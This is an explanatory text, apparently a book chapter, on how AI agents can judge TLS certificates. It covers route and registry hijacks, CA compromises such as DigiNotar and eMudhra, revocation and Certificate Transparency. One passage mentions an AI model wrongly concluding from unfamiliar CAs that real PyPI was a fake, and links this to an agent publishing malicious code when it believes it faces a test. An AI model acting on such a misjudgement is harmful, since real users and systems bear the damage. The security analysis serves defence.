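A CA that tests only for control of a name will issue a certificate to anyone who gains that control, even briefly. An attacker can do this by hijacking a route. The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach. In a route hijack, a network announces addresses that belong to someone else, and its neighbours start sending it the traffic for those addresses. The CA may then look up the correct address for www.example.com and still fetch its test file from the attacker's machine.

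In a 2018 demonstration, Birge-Lee and colleagues at Princeton hijacked routes to their own domains and obtained certificates for them from five leading CAs. Thieves used the same method in February 2022 to steal about $1.9 million from customers of the cryptocurrency exchange KLAYswap. They diverted traffic meant for a server of the South Korean company Kakao, obtained a certificate for the server's name, and used it to deliver altered code to the customers.

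The main defence is to run the test from several places. The industry body's ballot to require this, CA/Browser Forum (2024), cites the Princeton research as the most recent motive. Google reports that the method has worked against real hijacks that researchers staged ethically. From March 2025 CAs had to test from two additional locations, but for the first six months they could issue a certificate even if those locations disagreed. Since June 2026 the minimum has been four additional locations, at least 500 kilometres apart, of which only one may disagree. The minimum rises to five on 15 December.

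How well this works depends on the hijack. If the attacker announces the same block of addresses as the owner, each network chooses the better route from its own location, which is often the shorter one. The attacker then captures only part of the internet's traffic, and some of the CA's locations will probably still reach the real server. But routers use the more specific of two routes, so an attacker who announces a smaller block inside the owner's can draw traffic from almost everywhere, including all the CA's locations. The CA/Browser Forum therefore claims better protection only against "equally-specific" hijacks. It also requires the CA's locations to use networks that take measures against routing incidents, which should block some of the other hijacks.

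### Capturing the directory

Checking from many places doesn't help if every check relies on the same wrong source. Until recently a CA could look up a domain's contact address in WHOIS, the public directory of domain holders, and email a code to it. The registry for .mobi had moved its WHOIS server to a new name and let the old name, dotmobiregistry.net, expire. In August 2024 researchers at the security company watchTowr bought the old name for $20 and set up a WHOIS server there.

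More than 135,000 systems, including some that belonged to CAs, contacted that server within about a week because their software still used the old name. When the researchers started applying for a certificate for microsoft.mobi, the CA GlobalSign offered to send the approval email to an address the researchers had invented. They stopped there and did not obtain the certificate. The CAs had kept relying on a name after it changed owners, as websites did with polyfill.io.

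The CA/Browser Forum responded by banning emails to WHOIS contacts from July 2025. A CA that also sells domain names may still use contact details for the domains it sells. When it looks up a domain in WHOIS, it must start from the central server at IANA, the body that coordinates the internet's top-level names, and may not use a server address it stored more than 48 hours earlier.

In September 2026 attackers compromised the top-level domains of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as), according to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (6 October 2026). They changed authoritative DNS records, from which every honest lookup gets its answer, and obtained certificates for several Google domains and other organisations' domains. The attackers did not break into Google's systems, and Google saw no reason to think that the CAs had done anything wrong.

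Google did not list the certificates, but CAs record what they issue in public logs. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) reports that these logs contain 12 certificates for seven Google and YouTube domains. The .gh entries date from 22 September, the .sl entries from 25 September and the .as entries from 27 September. Let's Encrypt issued 11 of the certificates, and ZeroSSL, another CA, issued one.

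That search covered only a few names. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that the news site iTnews counted 32 certificates by comparing the logs with Chrome's list of blocked certificates. Nobody else had reproduced the count at the time. In each country, the attackers got most of their certificates within about 90 minutes.

Seven of the 12 certificates that The Hacker News found were wildcards, such as \*.google.com.gh. The web-file proof cannot support a wildcard, so the attackers presumably published DNS records, which fits Google's account. Every location from which a CA looked would have received the same false records, and the CAs' tests worked as designed. For a short time the attackers controlled what the world saw under google.com.gh. Each certificate correctly showed control of the name, but a visitor who took the name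 to mean Google would have been misled.

The CAs revoked the 12 certificates between 34 hours and more than six days after they first appeared in the logs. Google blocked the ones it knew of in Chrome through the browser's own emergency list. But *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google warned against relying on this, since it may have missed some domains and the list doesn't reliably protect people who use other software. An agent's tools are often such software. Many programming libraries don't check for revocation by default, so they would have kept accepting the certificates. To use one after the hijack ended, however, an attacker would have needed another way to divert the agent's traffic.

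Google advises domain owners to publish a CAA record, a DNS entry that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for a domain and can limit issuance to one account. Mascellino explains that this can't stop an attacker during a hijack, presumably because someone who controls the DNS records can change that one too. But restoring the record afterwards prevents the attacker from using an earlier successful test to get new certificates, which might otherwise be possible for up to 200 days.

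Attackers had probably captured a country's domain before. Cater (2017), in *tg Certificates Issued by Let's Encrypt*, noticed certificates for google.tg and other prominent names under Togo's domain, all dated 1 November 2017, and inferred a problem at the registry. Google's *Certificate Blocklist* records a second Togolese incident in August 2019. Multi-perspective validation is unlikely to prevent such cases, and the 2026 hijacks happened after it became compulsory.

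### Putting the key in the directory

If the CA's test depends on DNS anyway, a domain's owner could publish the website's key in DNS and do without the CA. For this to be safe the DNS answers need signatures, which DNSSEC provides. Each zone, such as "com" or "example.com", has its own key pair and signs its records. The zone above it publishes a hash of its public key, in what is known as a DS record, and signs that too:

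DS record for example.com = Hash("example.com" ‖ public key of example.com)

A resolver is configured with one key, the root's. It uses that key to check the DS record for "com", which identifies the key to accept for "com". It then uses the "com" key to check the DS record for example.com, and the example.com key to check the address of www.example.com. A forged answer fails because the forger can't produce the signature. DNSSEC can also prove that a record doesn't exist, so an attacker can't bypass these checks by pretending that a domain is unsigned.

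DANE, which the internet's standards body published in 2012, uses this chain to bind TLS keys to domain names. The owner of www.example.com publishes a DNS record containing the website's public key or certificate, or a hash of either. In one mode, the client accepts a matching key without involving a CA. In another, the record only restricts which certificates the client may accept, and the usual CA check still applies.

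An agent has to trust different parties under the two systems. With ordinary certificates, it trusts every CA in its root store to be right about every name, so a careless CA anywhere can issue a false certificate for www.example.com. It also trusts the registry, since whoever controls the registry can pass the CA's test. With DANE alone, the agent trusts the operators of the root, of "com" and of example.com, and the registrar the supplier uses to manage its domain. A failure in Ghana can't affect a name under "com". On this count DANE is the better design, because it removes a large group of trusted parties and adds no new ones.

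The following table assumes that the domain uses DNSSEC and, in the last column, that clients accept only the key in its DANE record.

| What the attacker captures | CA tests from several places | CA checks DNSSEC | DANE without a CA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the traffic to the website | Usually stops it | No help | Stops it |
| Nearly all traffic to the website | Little help | No help | Stops it |
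| DNS answers on their way to one location | Usually stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| The WHOIS server for a domain | No help | No help | Stops it |
| The registry | No help | Helps only if the attacker can't get false records signed | Helps only if the attacker can't get false records signed |

The last row is the weak point of both. Where a registry signs its records, an attacker inside the registry may be able to replace a domain's DS record with a hash of the attacker's own key, and the registry's system would then sign the false record. CAs have had to check DNSSEC signatures since March 2026, but this doesn't protect names that have no signatures. CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana* reports that .gh has none, even though about 99% of the Ghanaian users measured could have checked them.

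DANE would also make a captured registry harder to deal with afterwards. The CAs could revoke September's false certificates, and Google identified other victims from the entries those certificates left in public logs. DANE records have no comparable public log. Browser makers can drop a CA that performs badly, but nobody can drop Ghana's registry without cutting off every website under .gh. In any case, the major browsers don't check DANE, so an agent can't currently expect to find a usable record for most websites.

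### What an agent may infer

If the bookkeeper's agent connects to www.example.com and the certificate is valid, the agent is talking to whoever runs that site or to someone they have let act for them, such as a hosting company, unless somebody captured the name or a CA made a false statement. This is useful because it rules out nearly everyone else on the internet.

To conclude that it has reached the supplier, the agent must also know that the supplier runs www.example.com. A domain-validated certificate can't establish this, so the conclusion is no more reliable than the agent's source for the address. An organisation's name in the certificate helps if the agent can compare it, and preferably a registration number too, with details the bookkeeper supplied.

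The agent cannot infer from a valid certificate that the supplier is honest, or that the domain still belongs to the company that held it when the model was trained. The certificate also doesn't give the agent permission to do anything to the machine it has reached.

An agent can also infer too little from a valid certificate, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it treated unfamiliar CAs as a sign that PyPI was an imitation. A model's memory of CA names is a poor substitute for the root store, which changes every few months. If an unmodified public root store accepts the certificate, somebody has probably passed a CA's test for that name on the public internet, so the agent should seriously consider that the system may be real. This isn't conclusive, because testers can own public domains and can add their own root to the agent's machine. But before publishing malicious code, an agent should have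 much stronger evidence that its target is fake than an unfamiliar issuer.

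## When the organisations that vouch for names fail

The bookkeeper's agent accepts a certificate for www.example.com from any CA in its root store, so it gains little if the supplier has chosen a careful CA. An attacker can look for the CA that is easiest to deceive or break into, which means the protection of every name depends on the weakest CA.

### How the risks add up

Let a root store contain *n* CAs, each with the same chance *p* of a compromise in a given year, and let these chances be independent. All of them get through the year safely with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one fails is

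P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 150 certificate authorities (CAs) independently has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails that year is about 14%. A failure would therefore occur somewhere about every seven years, even though each CA would fail only once in a thousand years on average.

Those inputs are only illustrative. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counts 43 CA owners in Chrome's program, which at the same *p* gives about 4% a year, or 35% over ten years. Chrome accepts many more CA certificates than that: over 2,300, according to a Google figure from February 2025 repeated in SSLInsights' *Chrome Root Store Policy v1.6*. But the number of owners is the better value for *n* because, as Hurst points out, a company runs all its CA certificates with the same staff and controls.

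CAs also differ in how well they protect themselves. If 42 CAs each have a 0.01% chance of failing and one has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one fails is 5.4%. Removing the weak CA reduces this to 0.4%, while making the other 42 perfect would reduce it only to 5%. This is the main argument for expelling bad CAs.

The formula also wrongly assumes that CAs fail independently. CAs share software and auditors, sign one another's certificates and attract the same attackers. If failures cluster, a year is less likely to contain any failure for a given *p*, so the formula overstates that risk. But several CAs are more likely to fail together, and browser makers would find it hard to remove several at once without cutting off many honest websites.

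The value of *n* also depends on the client. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* describes a case discovered in 2025, in which the Croatian CA Fina issued certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS resolver. According to CyberInsider, Windows trusted Fina, but Firefox, Chrome and Safari did not.

### Limiting who can vouch for a name

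A CA's certificate can include name constraints, a field that limits the names for which that CA and any CA below it may issue certificates. A CA confined to .fr can't produce a working certificate for www.example.com, so its failure doesn't put that name at risk. Because the client enforces the limit, it holds even if someone steals the CA's key.

Browser makers can impose such limits themselves. In 2013 an intermediate CA under ANSSI, the French government's security agency, issued certificates for several Google domains. Google then restricted ANSSI to French domains in Chrome. But the large commercial CAs sell to customers everywhere and could not accept a narrow limit, so constraints do little to protect a name under "com".

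A CAA record also limits which CAs may issue certificates for a domain, but the CAs themselves enforce it. Since September 2017, every public CA has had to check this record before issuing a certificate. The agent's software doesn't check it, so it will accept a certificate from a CA that the record doesn't list. The record can therefore stop an attacker who tries to trick a CA whose systems work properly, but not one who controls those systems.

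### DigiNotar

The most damaging known failure of a CA was an intrusion at DigiNotar, a Dutch company whose customers included the Dutch government. The security company Fox-IT investigated and published its final report, *Black Tulip*, in August 2012.

The intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 through public web servers with outdated software, then moved through the office network to the servers that issued certificates. Those servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator login, which had a weak password, gave access to all of them. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in hardware modules that prevent copying, but this did not stop the intruder from using the keys, because someone who controls the server can have an active module sign whatever they like.

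The intruder produced the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT found evidence of 531, for names that included Google, Skype and the CIA. There may have been more, because the intruder had tampered with the logs. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed one for \*.google.com and did not warn browser makers or the public.

From 4 August somebody used that certificate to intercept the traffic of Google users in Iran, probably by forging DNS answers. Many browsers checked with DigiNotar's server that the certificate was still valid, so the server's logs recorded many victims' IP addresses. Fox-IT counted about 300,000, nearly all in Iran. The interceptors could read people's email and copy their login cookies, which give access to an account without a password.

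The interception was discovered at the end of August because Chrome had a built-in list of acceptable keys for Google's sites. The browser showed a warning to an Iranian user, who asked about it on a Google help forum. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, and browser makers removed the company's root certificates within days. The Dutch government took over DigiNotar's operations on 3 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

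Neither domain owners nor browser makers could see which certificates DigiNotar had signed. Largely in response, Google's engineers developed Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public, append-only certificate logs.

### Are some CAs too big to remove?

DigiNotar was small, but removing it caused trouble in the Netherlands, where Microsoft delayed its update at the government's request so that public services could replace their certificates. Comodo, a larger CA, had suffered an intrusion five months earlier. On 15 March 2011 an attacker used an Italian reseller's Comodo account to obtain nine certificates for seven domains, including domains belonging to Google, Yahoo and Microsoft. Comodo noticed within hours, revoked the certificates and alerted the browser makers, who blocked the certificates but kept Comodo in their root stores.

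Comodo behaved much better than DigiNotar, and the attacker had not controlled Comodo's own signing systems. But Comodo was also much bigger. The security researcher Moxie Marlinspike argued that year that browsers could not drop it without breaking between a fifth and a quarter of the secure web. All of these facts favoured keeping Comodo, so we can't tell from this case which of them stopped browsers from dropping it.

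Symantec provides a better test. By Google's count, it had issued more than 30% of the web's valid certificates in early 2015. Its own employees, not an intruder, had issued test certificates for google.com and other domains without the owners' permission. In 2017 it emerged that Symantec had also let outside companies issue certificates without supervising them properly. Google put the number of doubtful certificates at 30,000 or more. Symantec admitted to 127 and called Google's statements exaggerated.

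Nobody showed that an attacker had used any of these certificates, but Google decided to end trust in Symantec's old systems. Symantec sold the business to its competitor DigiCert in 2017. Chrome stopped accepting the older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October. Mozilla postponed its last step because more than 1% of the top million websites had not yet replaced their certificates. Symantec's size slowed its removal, which took about 15 months from Google's final plan, compared with a few days for DigiNotar.

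Browser makers have since adopted a gentler sanction, in which they reject certificates a CA issues after a certain date but accept older ones until they expire. Chrome dates each certificate by its timestamp in a public log, because a dishonest CA can backdate certificates, as the Chinese CA WoSign did in 2016. According to Chrome's notice *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, this method is meant to reduce disruption for existing customers. Chrome and Mozilla used it against Entrust in November 2024 over its compliance record, and Chrome used it against Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock from August 2025.

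Browser makers can withdraw trust gradually from a badly run certificate authority (CA), because most of its existing certificates are accurate. If an attacker has a CA's key, browser makers have to block the key immediately.

### A private key equal to four

In October 2026, the private keys of eight intermediate CAs belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company, were found to be compromised, though nobody had needed to steal them. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) recounts that a researcher contacted Google's root program about the CAs on Saturday 17 October, having signed a message with each key to prove the problem.

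These were elliptic-curve keys, for which the private key is a number *d* and the public key is a point *Q* on a curve:

Q = d × G

*G* is a fixed, public starting point, and multiplying it by *d* means adding *G* to itself *d* times by the curve's rules. Computing *Q* from *d* is easy, but finding *d* from *Q* is infeasible if *d* is a random 384-bit number, which has about 10¹¹⁵ possible values.

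eMudhra's eight values of *d* were all below 256. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, describes recovering all of them on a laptop in less than a second, by computing 1 × G, 2 × G and so on until the result matched the public key. One private key was the number 4. The certificates looked normal, because a point computed from a tiny *d* is as valid as any other, so the only way to find the fault was to try small numbers.

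Anyone who tried could have found the keys at any time since eMudhra created them in April 2025, and could then have issued certificates for any website. Six of the eight CAs were for websites and two were for signing software. Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, reports the company's explanation that one step of its key-generation procedure was faulty and that two independent audits missed it. Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* adds that a script error created the weak keys alongside the intended ones. Root programs rely heavily on audits when they judge a CA, and this failure weakens the case for doing so.

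Chrome blocked the keys on the evening of the report, and Firefox followed within hours. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident, Apple's devices blocked them from 19 October and Microsoft's platforms from 20 October. Chrome blocked the keys themselves because Sectigo, an older and larger CA formerly called Comodo, had also signed certificates for all eight, so removing only eMudhra's root would have left Sectigo's certificates trusted.

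Chrome and Mozilla also removed the eMudhra root above the eight CAs. On 22 October eMudhra announced that it was leaving the global website-certificate business, which it said brought in 1% of its revenue. It found no evidence of misuse, but nobody can rule it out, because recovering a key from a public certificate leaves no trace at the CA.

A second eMudhra root remained. Chrome stopped accepting certificates under this root if their earliest log timestamp was after 16 November because, according to Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, the company had not convincingly shown that the risk ended with the known weak keys. In the meantime, eMudhra had revoked eight more intermediate CAs because it could not document that it had handled their private keys safely, as Krčmář reports in *eMudhra zneplatnila dalších osm mezilehlých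 certifikátů*.

### When the mathematics is the common weakness

A flaw in a widely used algorithm could compromise many CAs at once, however well they guard their keys. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to stop trusting CA keys on P-256, a standard elliptic curve with 256-bit keys. Chrome will then show a full-page warning for any website whose certificate chain includes a CA with such a key. The rule covers root and intermediate CAs but not websites' own keys, although Google encourages owners to replace those too.

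Google says it is making the change to speed up the web's move to post-quantum cryptography (algorithms that should resist quantum computers) "to reflect increased urgency". Google sees two dangers in quantum computers: attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, and they could forge signatures (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*).

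This doesn't fully explain the rule, because CAs may replace P-256 with P-384, a larger curve that is not post-quantum either. Hurst, who founded Google's own CA, recalls a consensus that a quantum computer would break both curves together. The change makes more sense if P-256 has become weaker against ordinary computers. On 2 December the US government said that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect cryptography in use, and Mozilla has described a significant advance against at least one widely deployed system. Nobody has published the advance or said which algorithm it affects, so a weakness in P-256 is only a plausible inference.

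Hurst found 340 affected CA certificates belonging to eight of the 43 owners. About 23% of the web's unexpired certificates depend on those 340, though Google estimates 25%. Google's CA accounts for about 15 of the 23 percentage points, so most of the burden falls on Google itself.

Google gave CAs and website owners just over 100 days to replace the chains behind roughly a quarter of the web's certificates. The change is not a punishment, but it shows how much more easily browser makers can now withdraw trust. Hurst expects nearly all the present certificates to expire before the deadline. When Google began to act against Symantec, a certificate could last more than three years, so Symantec's size was a much bigger obstacle then than it would be today.

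eMudhra's keys were already on P-384, so a larger curve wouldn't have helped. Chrome's rule reduces the danger from an advance in mathematics, but a CA can still choose its keys badly.

### Cancelling a certificate

Once a CA has revoked a certificate, the relying party has to find out. In the oldest method, the CA publishes a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates, and the client downloads it. These lists can grow suddenly, as one CA's did in April 2014, when a flaw called Heartbleed exposed the private keys of many web servers. The list went from 22 kilobytes to 4.9 megabytes as the CA's customers replaced their certificates. Few people would wait for a download of that size before a web page opened.

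The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) avoids the download. The client sends the CA the serial number of one certificate, and the CA returns a signed status of good, revoked or unknown. This check delays the connection and lets the CA see which websites people visit.

The bigger problem is what a client should do when the status server doesn't answer. If it refuses to connect, it loses access to every website certified by a CA whose status server has broken down. Most browsers therefore treated the certificate as good, which engineers call failing open. In 2012 the Google engineer Adam Langley compared this kind of check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because an attacker who can intercept a connection to the website can usually block the status query too.

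In a partial remedy called stapling, the website attaches a recent status answer to its certificate. An attacker with a revoked certificate can leave the answer out, and the client can treat the omission as suspicious only if the certificate requires an answer, which few certificates ever did.

Revocation also depends on the CA knowing what it has signed. DigiNotar's OCSP server treated every certificate as good unless it was on the list of revoked ones, so it accepted false certificates that DigiNotar had not found. After the breach, DigiNotar changed the server to reject any certificate not on a list of known ones.

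OCSP is in decline. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service in August 2025, and Chrome had stopped routine checks long before. Browser makers now collect revocations themselves and send them to users in advance, so an attacker can't prevent the check by blocking a query when the user connects. Chrome's CRLSets contain a small selection of urgent revocations. Mozilla's OneCRL covers intermediate CAs, and its newer CRLite compresses the revocations of nearly all public certificates into a form small enough to send to every desktop copy of Firefox.

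The other response is to shorten certificate lifetimes, because revocation matters less when a certificate expires soon. Encryption Consulting gives the schedule the CA/Browser Forum adopted in April 2025. The last column below assumes that someone steals a website's key at a random point in the life of the longest permitted certificate, and that revocation doesn't work.

| Certificate issued | Longest lifetime | Average time the stolen key stays useful |
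|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | About 24 days |

Even the final limit leaves an attacker several weeks, and the KLAYswap thieves needed far less time. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days, which reduces the average to three days.

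The schedule doesn't protect against a stolen CA key, because whoever has the key can sign a new certificate every day until the CA's own certificate expires. eMudhra's original intermediate certificates were due to expire in April 2040.

### What reaches an agent's tools

Browser makers designed most of these defences for browsers, but agents often connect through a programming library or a command-line download tool such as curl. Helme explains that most of these clients check neither revocation nor CT by default.

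| Defence | Current Chrome or Firefox | Typical command-line client or library, with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Name constraints in a CA's certificate | Enforces them | Usually enforces them |
| Removal of a root | Arrives in an update | Arrives when somebody updates the list or program that the client uses |
| Distrust of new certificates only | Enforces it | Usually ignores it |
| CRLs and OCSP | Mostly replaced by pushed lists | Usually doesn't check |
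| Pushed revocation lists | Arrive within hours or days | Don't arrive |
| Expiry of a website's certificate | Enforces it | Enforces it |
| Ban on P-256 CA keys | Chrome only, from March 2027 | No effect unless the client's developers add a similar rule |

The third row follows from the format of the lists. A plain file of root certificates has no place for a condition such as "only if issued before 17 November", so its maintainer must keep the root or remove it entirely. If the root stays, the agent still accepts new certificates that Chrome rejects, and if it is removed, the agent loses access to honest websites whose old certificates still work in Chrome.

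In the eMudhra case, no certificates from the weak CAs had appeared in the public logs, so browsers that require logging could not have accepted a forgery even before the report. A Python program without that requirement could have accepted one at any time in the previous 18 months. The company says it completed its revocations within 14 hours, but they had no effect on such a program.

Many developers reacted quickly. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* records corrected versions of Python's usual CA list, dated 19 October, and of curl's, dated 20 October, as well as new releases of Go and Node.js. But Apple did not fix the copies of curl and git built into macOS until 9 November, according to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026). That was three weeks after it had blocked the keys elsewhere on its devices.

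A published fix also has to reach the machine the agent runs on. Brian Fox of the software-security company Sonatype told Greig that dozens of products contain their own lists of CAs, each may need a separate update, and most organisations have no inventory of them. Agents often run in containers, which are packaged copies of an operating system and its programs. A container built in September 2026 holds September's list until somebody rebuilds or updates it. If the bookkeeper's agent runs in that container, an attacker who can redirect its traffic can still use the number 4 to impersonate www.example.com.

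An agent that controls a real browser is better off, as long as the browser receives its updates. Chrome gets its revocation lists through background updates, which developers sometimes switch off in automated browsers to avoid unnecessary traffic.

Developers can test for this fault. The incident website runs servers whose certificates come from the compromised CAs, and a client that connects to one without an error still trusts those CAs. The test has to run in the agent's environment, with the same program and settings the agent uses, because the agent's copy of curl may still trust a CA that the developer's browser rejects.

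## Public logs: making false certificates visible

Certificate Transparency (CT), the logging system that followed the DigiNotar intrusion, lets anyone inspect the certificates that CAs issue. Log operators don't check whether an applicant controls www.example.com, and they accept false certificates from recognised CAs, so a log entry isn't evidence that a certificate is correct. The entry does make the certificate public, which gives the supplier a chance to find a false one and object. Cloudflare, which runs logs itself, describes the goal as detecting false certificates, not directly preventing them.

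### From submission to timestamp

Suppose the supplier renews its certificate for www.example.com.

1. The CA prepares a precertificate, which has the contents of the final certificate plus a marker that makes it unusable, and sends it to several logs.
2. Each log confirms that the precertificate comes from a CA it recognises. It returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time.
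3. The CA copies the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the supplier.
4. Each log adds the entry to a tree of hashes and signs the new value at the top.
5. A browser that connects to the website checks the SCTs with the public keys of the logs it accepts.
6. Monitors, which are programs that download every new entry, alert the supplier if its name appears in a certificate it didn't request.

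The browser relies on a promise, so it may accept a certificate that is not yet in any log. Hardman gives 24 hours as the typical limit for adding an entry, and during that time an attacker can use a false certificate before any monitor sees it. Newer logs are much faster. Valsorda (2026), in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th*, describes one with a limit of 60 seconds. This log is for certificates that expire in the second half of 2026 ("2026h2"), because operators now divide logs by expiry date so that they can close old ones. In August, submissions jumped from about 20 a second to between 100 and 400, and the log rejected most of them for half an hour. It still added every submission it had accepted within the time limit, and CAs could use other logs meanwhile.

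### A log with eight certificates

A log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Take a log with eight certificates, *c*₁ to *c*₈. The operator hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains:

h₁ = Hash(c₁), h₂ = Hash(c₂), … h₈ = Hash(c₈)

h₁₂ = Hash(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = Hash(h₃ ‖ h₄), h₅₆ = Hash(h₅ ‖ h₆), h₇₈ = Hash(h₇ ‖ h₈)

h₁₂₃₄ = Hash(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄), h₅₆₇₈ = Hash(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈)

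root = Hash(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

Changing one letter in any certificate changes the root. (Real logs also put one marker before a certificate and a different one before a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.)

Suppose the supplier's certificate is *c*₃ and a client already has the signed root. To prove that *c*₃ is in the log, the operator sends three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The client hashes *c*₃ itself and works upwards:

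h₃₄ = Hash(h₃ ‖ h₄)

h₁₂₃₄ = Hash(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

root = Hash(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

If the result equals the signed root, *c*₃ is in the log. Engineers call the three hashes an inclusion proof. The client didn't need the other seven certificates, and the operator couldn't have invented hashes that gave the right root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log with 2³⁰ entries (about a billion), the proof contains 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Without the tree, the client would have to download the hash of every entry, about 34 gigabytes in total.

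A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries and has not changed or removed old ones. Suppose a monitor saved the root when the log had six certificates, and now sees the root for eight:

old root = Hash(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆)

new root = Hash(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ Hash(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈))

The operator sends h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈, and the monitor computes both roots from them. If the operator had replaced *c*₃ in the meantime, h₁₂₃₄ would have changed, and no single value for it could produce both the old root and the new one. Only someone who has kept the old root can check the proof.

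### How logging became compulsory

Browser makers got CAs to use the logs by threatening to reject unlogged certificates. Chrome started with extended-validation certificates in 2015. That September, Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had not requested, which led to the discovery of Symantec's test certificates. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. Chrome extended the rule to every CA for certificates issued after April 2018, and Apple followed that October. Firefox did not require logging until February 2025, according to Random Number Digest's *February, 2025* (2025).

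Chrome now rejects any publicly trusted certificate without enough SCTs. Google's *Certificate Transparency* explains that the browser checks the number of SCTs, who operates the logs, and whether Chrome accepted each log at the relevant times. A certificate typically needs two SCTs, or three if it lasts more than 180 days. Chrome also used to require at least one SCT from a Google log, but Google's *Chrome CT Policy Update* announced that this requirement would end with Chrome 100, released in 2022.

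Some organisations avoided logging their certificates because the logs publish the names of internal systems and unreleased products. Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* reports that DigiCert is removing the option to keep its public certificates out of the logs.

### Would anyone notice in time?

The logs should deter CAs and attackers from making false certificates, provided that four things are true:

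- Clients reject certificates that no log has accepted.
- Each log shows everyone the same entries.
- The owners of names watch the logs.
- Somebody acts on a discovery before the certificate has done its harm.

The major browsers satisfy the first condition, with some exceptions. They don't require logging for certificates from a private CA that an organisation has added to its own computers, and administrators can turn the check off. *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, for example, explains how to disable it on US government computers for chosen CAs or domains. The tools that agents use outside browsers are a much larger gap.

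A dishonest operator could break the second condition by keeping two versions of its tree. It would give an attacker an SCT for a false certificate, but show monitors a version without that certificate. Each version would pass its own consistency proofs, so the fraud would be discovered only if people who had seen different versions compared their roots. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* argues that nobody needs to trust a log's operator if clients fully verify inclusion and consistency, and also that everyone has the same view of the log. But *Preventing transparency log key misuse with confidential computing* (Sachde, 2024) points out that browsers do not check every SCT against the log, and that they require two SCTs to limit the damage a bad operator can do.

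Engineers once proposed that clients compare roots with each other or ask outside auditors about certificates the clients had seen. Hardman notes that such questions reveal which websites a person visits, and that the draft standard for these exchanges was abandoned in 2018. Chrome checks only a small sample of SCTs. In practice, the main protection against a split view is therefore the number of parties an attacker needs. An attacker used to need one corrupt or compromised CA to get a false certificate, and now also needs the keys of at least two log operators to keep it hidden.

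Log keys can be stolen. In May 2020 DigiCert had to retire one of its logs after attackers got into the server through a flaw in its management software. DigiCert found no sign that they had used the log's key. If they had, a second log from another operator would have limited what they could do with it.

### Who reads the logs?

In 2019 Li and colleagues tested whether domain owners could rely on monitors. They compared five monitoring services on 6,000 popular websites, covering about three million certificates. None of the services could guarantee a complete list of a domain's certificates, and for some domains even the five lists combined were probably incomplete. An attacker's certificate could therefore be in a public log without the owner receiving an alert about it.

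Most owners could hardly run their own monitor instead, because the smallest useful set of logs produced about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day. These numbers are seven years old and the services have changed since, but certificates now expire sooner, so the logs receive more of them for each website.

Even an expert owner can fail to check the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for Cloudflare's DNS resolver at 1.1.1.1, all of which were in public logs. Fina said it had made them for internal testing and had entered the wrong addresses. The certificates had obvious faults, since they also listed unregistered domain names, and one named a fictional company, TEST D.D.

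Cloudflare operates logs and offers its customers a monitoring service, but it missed all of these certificates. The service did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare had also not turned on alerts for all its own domains, because it had not filtered them well enough and received more than its staff could review. Any large organisation could have the same problem with alerts, since an owner with thousands of routine renewals has to find the one certificate that nobody requested.

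An outsider posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued. Two people then submitted them to Cloudflare's programme for reporting security flaws, which misjudged both reports. Cloudflare's engineers noticed a message about them on a public mailing list on the morning of 3 September. Microsoft, whose products trusted Fina, was blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked the last of them by the next morning.

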